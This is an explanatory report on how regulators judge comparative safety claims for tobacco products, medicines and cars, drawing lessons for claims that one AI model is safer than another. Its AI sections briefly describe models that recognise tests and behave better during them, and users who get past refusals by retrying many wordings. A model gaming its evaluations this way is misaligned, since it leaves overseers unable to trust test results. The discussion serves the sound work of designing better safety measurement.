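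It is harder to establish what people would have done without the product. In a 2022 survey that the FDA cites, about 25% of adult pouch users also smoked, 34% had given up smoking and 41% had never smoked. An example with 100 such users assumes that pouches do 10% of the harm of smoking, that those who still smoke have not cut down, and that those who never smoked would otherwise use nothing. If all 34 former smokers quit because of pouches, the group avoids 30.6 units of harm, where one unit is the harm from one person's smoking, and adds 6.6, a net reduction of 24. If only five quit because of pouches and the other 29 would have quit anyway, the group avoids 4.5 units and adds 9.5, a net increase of 5. The harm avoided equals the harm added if ten quit because of pouches. The survey alone can't show how many did, and many of those who had never smoked had used other tobacco, which would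 make the result more favourable.

Swedish Match's original application for snus modelled several scenarios, some of which benefited public health and some of which harmed it. In 2016 the FDA refused to choose between them because the company had not shown which were more likely. The FDA later changed its mind because a new study found that the claim made smokers aged 25 and over more interested in buying snus, while non-users' interest stayed very low. The study measured intentions, though, and included nobody under 18.

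The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A product that prevents 90 units of harm among middle-aged smokers but causes 80 among teenagers still reduces total harm. The FDA says it considers how benefits and harms are distributed across the population as well as the net effect, but it has no formula for weighing one group against another.

### Free speech and the cost of caution

Tobacco companies argued that section 911 violated the First Amendment because it can stop them from making true claims. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government may restrict commercial speech if it has a substantial interest and the restriction is no broader than necessary. The judges thought the history of "light" cigarettes justified reviewing claims in advance, because corrections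 would come too late for people who were already addicted.

An e-cigarette maker and a trade group brought another challenge to the rule in *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019). They objected that they would need permission even to say accurately that a product lacked some substance. Another appeals court upheld the rule and held that Congress could require manufacturers to prove their claims before making them. An accurate statement that a product is free of one chemical can still lead people to believe that the whole product is safe.

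Others object that the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. When the FDA approved the General Snus claim, more than five years after the application, the magazine Reason wrote that the company had at last received "permission to tell the truth". The R Street Institute's *FDA rejects plea to correct smokeless tobacco warnings* had earlier called the required warnings on snus "egregiously inaccurate". That criticism goes too far for the mouth cancer warning, given the chemicals in snus, but the complaint about delay is serious. If accurate advertising would have led 1,000 smokers to switch to a product with 10% of the harm, blocking it forgoes a benefit equal to 900 smokers quitting.

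How much harm the delay does depends on whether smokers act on such claims. In the ZYN study, 44% of smokers who saw the advertisement without the claim thought ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, compared with 48% of those who saw it with the claim. They saw the advertisement only once, and years of advertising might have a larger effect. But these results suggest that approving an accurate claim is not enough to correct smokers' beliefs quickly.

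### What carries over to AI

Laboratory measures can fail for AI much as they did for cigarettes, because people adjust to the product. Suppose one chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests and another refuses 95%, so the second answers half as many. If a determined user tries ten wordings of a request with the first and twenty with the second, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting an answer is almost the same, at 65% and 64%. A company that advertises a refusal rate should therefore also measure how often people eventually get what they asked for. A similar problem arises when a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. Cigarette filters had the same flaw, because their ventilation holes stayed open on the smoking machine but smokers often covered them.

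The population test matters for AI too. If a chatbot has a reputation for safety, a hospital may give it work that would otherwise have been left to staff, and parents may allow it when they would have forbidden a chatbot before. These are new users in the FDA's sense, and a comparison with a rival's chatbot leaves them out. A frontier claim raises the same question about a whole company, because its entry may speed up other companies.

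The distinction between exposure and risk is also useful for AI. Most of AI companies' evidence is about exposure, meaning how often a model refuses, deceives or gives in to an attack in tests. It rarely shows that fewer people come to harm. Under a rule like section 911, a company with only that evidence could advertise the test result only if it showed that customers did not take the result as proof of a safer product and that less harm was reasonably likely to follow.

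The FDA's method is much harder to apply to AI. The agency could compare snus with cigarettes because doctors had spent decades counting deaths from the same diseases among users of both. AI models change too fast for anyone to build such a record, or to judge a new model by an older one's record, as ZYN was judged by the record of snus. Much of the harm from AI also falls on people who never used the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and a survey of customers would miss them.

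There is also no agreed measure of the harm AI does. To apply the population test to a chatbot, someone would have to measure a teenager's worsening depression, a cyberattack on a hospital and a small chance of a pandemic in the same units.

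## How drug regulators treat claims that one medicine is safer

In the United States, a drug company needs approval for a medicine, but it can usually publish an advertisement comparing that medicine with a rival's without asking permission first. The company must already have proof that the comparison is true, and it must send the advertisement to the FDA when the advertisement first runs. A tobacco company, by contrast, must get permission before it claims that its product is less harmful than another.

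### Why approval does not rank medicines

FDA approval does not prove that a drug is safer than its rivals. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that because every drug has side effects, the agency calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as the label directs. A riskier drug needs a larger or more certain benefit. A cancer drug that sometimes causes fatal infections can pass this test, while a headache pill with the same risk would fail. Two drugs for the same disease can both pass even if one harms twice as many patients as the other.

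A federal regulation, 21 CFR 202.1(e)(6), bars advertisements from suggesting that a drug is safer than another "in some particular" unless substantial evidence demonstrates the difference (the wording is reproduced in LegalFix's *Prescription-drug advertisements*). A company therefore has to prove the specific advantage it claims. Evidence that a drug is safer for the stomach, for example, will not support a claim that it is safer for the heart. The rule also covers implied claims, such as printing two drugs' test results side by side.

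Congress requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. This usually requires a trial in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random and decide beforehand what to measure and how. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported in February that the FDA would by default accept one such trial, with confirmatory evidence, for approval. A company that wants to call its drug safer than another will normally need a trial that includes both drugs.

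### Why rates from separate trials mislead

A 2026 television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa shows how much a side-effect rate depends on the trial. In a trial of people who had never had treatment, 3% of patients on Brukinsa developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, over about two years. In a trial of people whose disease had come back or resisted earlier drugs, 7% did so over three and a half years.

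The second trial also tested a competing drug, ibrutinib, and 17% of the patients on it developed atrial fibrillation, about 2.4 times the rate for Brukinsa in the same trial. Comparing that 17% with Brukinsa's 3% in the other trial would make ibrutinib's rate look almost six times as high.

The FDA's guidance lists several ways the groups being compared can differ, including length of treatment, stage of disease, patients' other medicines, how doctors detect and record an outcome, and whether doctors know which treatment a patient received. Random assignment within one trial makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The agency sometimes accepts a comparison with patients outside the trial, for instance when the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

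### What the FDA objected to in 2025 and 2026

In a letter of 12 May 2026, the FDA told BeOne that its advertisement for Brukinsa was misleading, even though the figures comparing the drug with ibrutinib came from a single trial. The advertisement showed a woman worrying about "cardiac complications", described Brukinsa as "proven superior" to another drug of its type, and then gave the heart figures. The FDA concluded that viewers would think Brukinsa had a lower risk of heart problems than ibrutinib, which nobody had demonstrated. It acknowledged that the difference in atrial fibrillation had passed the trial's own test of statistical significance, but objected that the trial was too small to demonstrate a clinically meaningful difference.

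That is a strict reading, because the gap between 17% and 7% is wide and a trial that is too small is more likely to miss a real difference than to show a false one. But small trials that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. The advertisement also generalized from one heart problem to heart safety, and then to finding the "best" treatment. According to its small print, 10% of patients on Brukinsa had mild or moderate cardiovascular side effects, compared with 6% on an older drug combination.

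BeOne had 15 working days to respond to the "untitled letter", which is milder than a formal warning. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) counts ten untitled letters about prescription drugs that the FDA posted in the second quarter of the year. Another of the ten concerned Alymsys, a near-copy of the cancer drug Avastin. The FDA had approved Alymsys because it had no clinically meaningful differences from Avastin, so its maker had no basis for a brochure that made it look safer.

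In a letter of April 2025, the FDA objected to claims based on weaker evidence. Mayne Pharma's slides for doctors described the oestrogen in its contraceptive Nextstellis as "low-impact" and implied that the pill was safer than others. The FDA found that many of the cited studies had been done in cells or animals, and that neither of the two sources for one chart included a direct comparison of the oestrogens. Mayne had also presented differences in blood measurements as statistically significant, although the study had not set in advance how large a difference would matter. One slide told doctors to draw no clinical conclusions from these results, but the FDA did not think this corrected the impression. The agency later closed the case, writing that the company appeared to have addressed the violations.

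### Vioxx: which drug caused the difference?

People can disagree about what even a large randomised trial of two drugs shows. Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In its VIGOR trial, published in 2000, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach or gut events per 100 patient-years (100 patients treated for a year, or 50 for two), while those on naproxen had 4.5.

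Patients on rofecoxib also had 20 heart attacks, against 4 among those on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it argued had protected the heart much as aspirin does.

The trial could not settle this, because comparing two drugs gives only the ratio between their risks. A ratio of 5 could mean that rofecoxib multiplied the risk of a heart attack by five and naproxen had no effect, or that rofecoxib had no effect and naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks. It could also mean that rofecoxib doubled the risk and naproxen cut it by 60%, since 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. A patient choosing between the two drugs would face the same relative risk in each case, but a patient choosing between rofecoxib and no drug would not.

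CLASS, a trial of the similar drug celecoxib, had found no increase in heart risk, but it was a poor guide to rofecoxib. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, which reports on a later trial of such painkillers, notes that patients in CLASS could take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts. One of the comparison drugs was ibuprofen, which researchers later suspected of weakening that protection. Patients on rofecoxib in VIGOR and on celecoxib in CLASS had similar yearly rates of cardiovascular events, and the trials differed in the rates among patients on the comparison drugs.

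The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo, which cannot protect the heart. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had events such as heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a ratio of 1.92. Naproxen may still have given some protection in VIGOR, but it could not explain why rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk in APPROVe. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, almost four years after it published VIGOR.

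The difference in APPROVe became clear only after 18 months of treatment, so a one-year trial might have missed it. How a company counts harms matters as much as how long the trial runs. In VIGOR, rofecoxib patients had 21 fewer of the most dangerous stomach events, such as major bleeds (16 against 37), but 16 more heart attacks. An advertisement that mentioned only the stomach events could have been accurate and still left out most of what a patient needed to know. The published article also omitted three of the 20 heart attacks, because the count of heart problems had stopped a month before the count of stomach problems.

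### How to show that a drug is no worse

Companies often want to show only that a new drug is about as safe as an existing one. To do this, they use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug could be worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says the aim for safety is to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect.

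Suppose a company sets a margin of 1.3, so that it will tolerate a risk up to 30% higher than the existing drug's. Its trial gives a risk ratio of 0.95, meaning 5% fewer harms on the new drug, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.13. The top of the interval is below 1.3, so the company can say that its drug is not unacceptably worse. It cannot say that the drug is safer, because the interval includes 1 and the true risk could be 13% higher. Other results would call for other readings:

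| Risk ratio | 95% interval | Not unacceptably worse? | Safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.13 | Yes | Not shown |
| 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.39 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.15 | 1.03 to 1.28 | Yes | No, it is riskier |

The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes the equivalent case for drugs' benefits, where a treatment passes even though the trial shows it to be inferior. "Non-inferior" means only that the drug was not worse by more than the margin, so readers need to know the margin to tell how much worse it could be.

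The margin also needs to be expressed as a number of people harmed. If the existing drug causes heart attacks in 2% of patients, a margin of 1.3 allows up to 2.6%, or 6,000 extra heart attacks among a million patients. That increase might be acceptable if the new drug prevents many more serious bleeds, but it would not be if the drug had no other advantage.

Some companies express the margin as a difference in percentage points, so the relative increase in harm it allows depends on how many patients on the existing drug come to harm. A margin of two points allows a 20% increase if 10% of those patients do, as the planners expected, but a 50% increase if only 4% do. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins of this kind in heart trials and found that almost a quarter of the results changed. None of the ten analyses that lost their claim to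 non-inferiority had included a warning that this could happen.

A badly run trial makes non-inferiority easier to show. If patients forget their pills, swap treatments or drop out, the two groups become more alike. In a trial meant to show that one drug is better, this usually hides a real advantage and the company can't make its claim, but in a non-inferiority trial it hides a real disadvantage. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

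### PRECISION: what a trial of 24,081 people could support

After rofecoxib was withdrawn, the FDA let celecoxib stay on sale but required a trial of its effects on the heart (Reed and Nissen, 2019, *NSAID choice*). The PRECISION trial randomly assigned 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. They took part for almost three years on average. Specialists who did not know which drug a patient had taken decided whether each event counted as a death from cardiovascular causes, a heart attack or a stroke. The margin in the main analysis was 1.33.

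The group sizes in the table come from *Association of Systolic Blood Pressure Time in Target Range With Cardiovascular Events*, a later analysis of the same patients, and the results come from *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics*.

| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,072 | 7,969 | 8,040 |
| Had an event, all patients | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Had an event while on the drug | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

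Celecoxib had the lowest rate in both rows, but the gaps were small. *Balancing the evidence* gives a hazard ratio (a risk ratio that allows for time) of 0.90 against naproxen (interval 0.71 to 1.15) and 0.81 against ibuprofen (interval 0.65 to 1.02). Both intervals stay below the margin and include 1. Celecoxib therefore passed as no worse for the heart, but its maker, Pfizer, could not call it safer. For serious stomach events the ratios were 0.71 and 0.65, and neither interval included 1, so the trial did support a claim of fewer stomach problems.

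About 69% of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, and 27% left the study's follow-up altogether. To see why that matters, suppose a drug doubles a 2% risk to 4%, but seven in ten patients give it up on the first day and go back to 2%. The risk in the whole group is

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.6%,

so a drug that doubles the risk appears to raise it by only 30%. PRECISION's patients stopped at many different times, which would have diluted the results less than this. Counting only events that happened on the drug gives a useful check, and celecoxib passed that too. But the people who keep taking a drug are often those whom it suits, so the check is imperfect.

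In 2018 the FDA allowed the label to report that celecoxib was non-inferior to the other two drugs at 100 milligrams twice a day, the dose most patients had taken. The agency kept the boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes, which is the most prominent kind of warning.

The warning and the trial result are compatible, because PRECISION had no placebo group. The trial showed only that celecoxib was not much worse than naproxen and ibuprofen, which may themselves affect the heart. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* describes an analysis of six placebo-controlled trials, in which celecoxib raised cardiovascular risk by about 80% at 200 milligrams twice a day and roughly tripled it at 400 milligrams twice a day. A company selling celecoxib could have chosen either the reassuring comparison with other painkillers or the alarming comparison with a placebo, and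 both would have been accurate.

### How a chain of passes lowers the standard

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the comparator for the next one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, patients can end up with a treatment that nobody would have accepted in place of the original. Researchers call this "biocreep" (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*). Similar risk creep can occur when AI developers measure each release against the models already on sale.

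A non-inferiority margin does not prevent safety from declining over a series of drugs. Suppose the original drug harms 2% of patients and each of four successors is 15% riskier than the one before. Given a large enough trial, each could pass against its predecessor with a risk ratio margin of 1.3. The fourth would harm about 3.5% of patients, which is 75% more than the original. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin does not prevent treatments' effects from getting worse on average.

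*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or valves from different manufacturers often allowed a non-inferiority margin above 1.5, even where the new device offered no clear benefit in return. It also warns of biocreep, in which small losses in performance add up, when companies test each new generation of device only against the one before.

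As one remedy, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing each margin partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo. The allowance then applies to the whole chain instead of restarting with each new drug.

### What a comparison of AI models would need

A developer that calls its model "as safe as" a rival's should state its margin both as a ratio and as a number of people. Few people would accept "no more than 30% worse" for instructions that help someone make a poison, even if they would accept it for rude answers. Some harms may be so rare, and the acceptable margin so narrow, that no affordable number of test runs could show whether the model stays within it.

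The developer should also register its plan with an outside body before the first run. The plan would name the main measure, the scenarios, the judges, the number of runs and the date when counting stops for every kind of harm. Drug companies already enter trials in public registers, which lets outsiders notice when a company leaves out a result or replaces the measure it first chose. Registration would likewise make it easier to catch a developer that tested six rivals and published results for only three.

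The comparison must also use the current version of the rival's model. The celecoxib that pharmacies sell today is the same chemical that PRECISION tested, but an AI company can change a model's filters or instructions overnight without changing the model's name. A claim to be safer should therefore lapse when either company substantially changes its model, unless someone repeats the test.

The results should cover every serious harm in the plan, as VIGOR's heart attacks show. In this invented example, two models cause the same total number of harms:

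| Harms per million conversations | New model | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages self-harm | 70 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Helps with fraud | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 1.0 |

The new model's maker could truthfully advertise 30% less encouragement of self-harm. It could also claim that the model is no worse overall, which would hide a 60% increase in help with fraud. A parent and a bank need the separate rows to judge the model for themselves, and they may reach opposite conclusions.

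AI testers could also add a third group to their comparisons, as the EMA recommends drug trials do with a placebo where ethics permit. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial was too insensitive to show that the new drug is as good. For AI, the third group could be an older model that is known to misbehave. If it scores as well as the two new models, perhaps because all three detect that they are being tested, the new models' equal scores are no evidence that they are equally safe. Running a bad model in a closed simulation harms nobody, whereas patients given a placebo may suffer.

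Testers could guard against biocreep by comparing new models with the same older model each year. Companies regularly retire their models, so someone would have to keep a working copy of the older one.

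## How car regulators treat claims to be the safest

American car makers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and they can advertise a car as safe without prior approval. But the best-known evidence of a car's safety comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has crash-tested new models since the late 1970s and publishes the results, now as ratings of one to five stars.

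### What the stars compare

In the frontal test, as NHTSA describes it, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with two dummies belted into the front seats, one the size of an average man and the other the size of a small woman. Instruments measure the forces on each dummy, and the agency converts the readings into a probability of serious injury and then into a star rating. The test is the same for every maker's cars, and the makers don't run it themselves.

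Hitting a fixed barrier is like meeting an identical car head-on, so the test leaves out the advantage that a heavy car has over a light one. Suppose a 4,000-pound car and a 2,000-pound car, both with five stars, collide head-on at 35 miles per hour and lock together. The wreck moves in the heavier car's direction at

(4,000 × 35 − 2,000 × 35) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 12 miles per hour.

The heavier car's speed changes by about 23 miles per hour and the lighter car's by about 47, although both changed by about 35 in the test. The crash is much worse for the people in the lighter car than the test that earned it five stars. NHTSA therefore tells buyers to compare frontal ratings and overall scores only between cars within 250 pounds of each other. Buyers can compare side ratings between cars of any weight, because the same moving barrier hits every car in that test.

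NHTSA also has guidelines for carmakers that advertise their star ratings, summarised in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. A carmaker should not add the ratings for two seats together to claim a "double" star rating. If it advertises the side-crash rating for the front seat, it should also give the rating for the rear seat.

### The Model 3's "lowest probability of injury"

On 7 October 2018 Tesla wrote on its blog that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. Ten days later the agency's chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to stop making the claim. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019), Morrison wrote that it was "impossible to say" from the frontal results or overall scores whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star vehicles. Leftlane News' *Docs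 reveal NHTSA's criticism of Tesla Model 3 safety claims* reports that the agency also wrote that saying a midsize sedan had a lower probability of injury than a larger SUV could suggest "misunderstanding safety data, an intention to mislead the public, or both".

Tesla refused, and its deputy counsel, Al Prescott, replied on 31 October that its statements were "based on sound public data". Tesla had calculated the probabilities from NHTSA's published data on nearly 1,000 vehicles. According to Green Car Reports, Tesla's lawyers added that so many cars had five stars that makers needed a way to tell them apart.

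The lawyers had a point about the stars, since a rating that most cars achieve does little to help buyers choose. But Tesla's calculation ranked cars more precisely than the tests could support. NHTSA normally crashes one example of a model in each test, so nobody knows how much the result would change if it crashed a second. The lawyers also argued that the Model 3's weight was close to the average, but that doesn't make its frontal result comparable with a much heavier SUV's.

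The agency asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the claim was unfair or deceptive. It was the second time NHTSA had sent Tesla such a notice, according to The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information*. The public learned of the dispute only in August 2019, when the Los Angeles Times (2019) and others reported on letters that the legal transparency group PlainSite had obtained. The claim was still on Tesla's website. The commission does not appear to have taken public action over it.

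### Tesla's miles per crash

Crash ratings show how well a car protects people in a crash. Claims about how well driver assistance prevents crashes are a closer parallel to AI companies' claims, because the software changes every few weeks and the company making the claim holds most of the data.

For years Tesla published quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for all American cars. These figures made Autopilot look about nine times as safe as the American average.

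Much of that gap could come from where people use the system. Suppose drivers crash 0.25 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million on other roads, whether they use driver assistance or not. If 90% of the miles with the system are on motorways, its users will crash once every 2.35 million miles. If other drivers do only 30% of their miles on motorways, they will crash once every 678,000. The system would look three and a half times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

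Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, while the national figure came from government crash data that include milder collisions. If only a third of the crashes in those data set off an airbag, the mismatch would make Autopilot look three times as safe. In this invented case, the two effects together would produce a more than tenfold gap, so a ninefold gap alone is not enough to show that Autopilot prevents crashes.

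Teslas are also newer than the average car, and different people drive them. Comparing against Tesla's figure for its own cars without Autopilot mostly corrects for this, since it covers the same make and the same kind of crash. This reduces the advantage from nine times to 6.4 times, but doesn't account for the difference in roads. Tesla has since published figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, that separate motorways from other roads. Those figures still measure the software and an attentive driver together, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone.

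### The name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the wording of Tesla's advertising, not to its statistics. From May 2021, Tesla advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said its system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with those features could not drive themselves when Tesla began advertising them and still could not in December 2025.

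An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that Tesla could avoid the sales suspension by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. Tesla complained that "not one single customer" had reported a problem.

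On 17 February 2026 the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek (2026) notes that in January Tesla had also withdrawn Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, a paid subscription.

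California's threat to stop sales got a result that NHTSA's letter did not, but only after the advertising had run for more than four years. European regulators have more power earlier, because Tesla needs their approval before it can offer the system. Tesla was backing away from the Full Self-Driving name in October 2026 to help secure that approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

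### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its safety claims are much easier to check than Tesla's because it publishes its mileage and identifies each crash it counts.

Waymo's researchers compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The article covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of all driverless-car companies, and the human crash rate from police records and state mileage data.

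For the human baseline, they used only the areas where Waymo operates, counted only passenger vehicles and left out motorways, where Waymo's taxis did not yet carry the public. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the about 32% that people don't report to the police.

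The study sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer of these with an injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). It also had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

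A newer Waymo study adds the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, examined 127 million miles up to September 2025. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo does more of its driving late at night than people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Against that baseline, Waymo's reductions were:

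| Crashes with | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag going off | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

Waymo's running total reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Part of that reduction comes from raising the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so even a large error in the adjustment would leave Waymo's crash rate well below the human rate.

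### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with unreported crashes in a different way. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Many of the others were trivial, because until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact. Comparing every driverless report with human drivers' police reports would therefore have made driverless cars look more than four times as dangerous as they were.

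Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reported to the police. The IIHS study supports Waymo's own conclusion, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

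The average human drives an older car with fewer safety features, but this explains very little of why Waymo has fewer injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

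Other limits are harder to remove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results can't be extended to a snowy mountain road, or to another company's cars. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for the institute to calculate its crash rate, a gap much like the one in AI companies' incident reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But this method can't show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

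A lower rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. If Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, 100 Waymo miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. The service reduces injury crashes if more than 18 of those 100 miles replace miles that someone would have driven. That seems likely for a taxi service, but crash rates don't show how passengers would otherwise have traveled. The FDA considers a similar question when it asks how many of a product's users are new to nicotine.

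### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have a checklist for studies of this kind, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It requires them to reconcile different definitions of a crash and to match the roads and places they compare as closely as the data allow. Its lead author, Scanlon, works at Waymo, which designs its studies to comply with the checklist. The institute's researchers also cite it, and its advice is sound despite Waymo's involvement.

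The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile, not miles per crash as Tesla does. Suppose one system goes a million miles between crashes against a baseline of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both beat their baselines by 250,000 miles, so they look equally good, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its baseline and the second has 50% fewer.

Studies must also count the same unit for a company's cars and for human drivers. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless taxi company counts one crashed vehicle whenever one of its cars has a collision. If it compared that rate with the human rate of 1.9 crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look over 70% worse. Mismatched definitions can therefore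 make a company look more dangerous as well as safer.

### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are rare enough that even Waymo doesn't claim to have shown a reduction in them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to go. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, the chance that it would drive *m* hundred million miles without a death would be

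e^(−1.09*m*).

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet does no worse than human drivers, this chance must fall to 5%. That gives

*m* = ln(20) ÷ 1.09 ≈ 2.75, or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. A single death raises the requirement, even if another driver caused it:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
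|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the American rate at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which lowers the first figure to about 267 million miles. Waymo has now driven slightly more than that, but some crashes involving its cars have been fatal. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The national rate also differs from the rate on the city streets where Waymo drives, because it includes motorways and country roads.

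Showing that a car is safer takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. That is 18 times what Waymo has driven, and the software would change many times over that distance. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which gives a good estimate of the service's safety record but a weaker estimate of the current version's safety.

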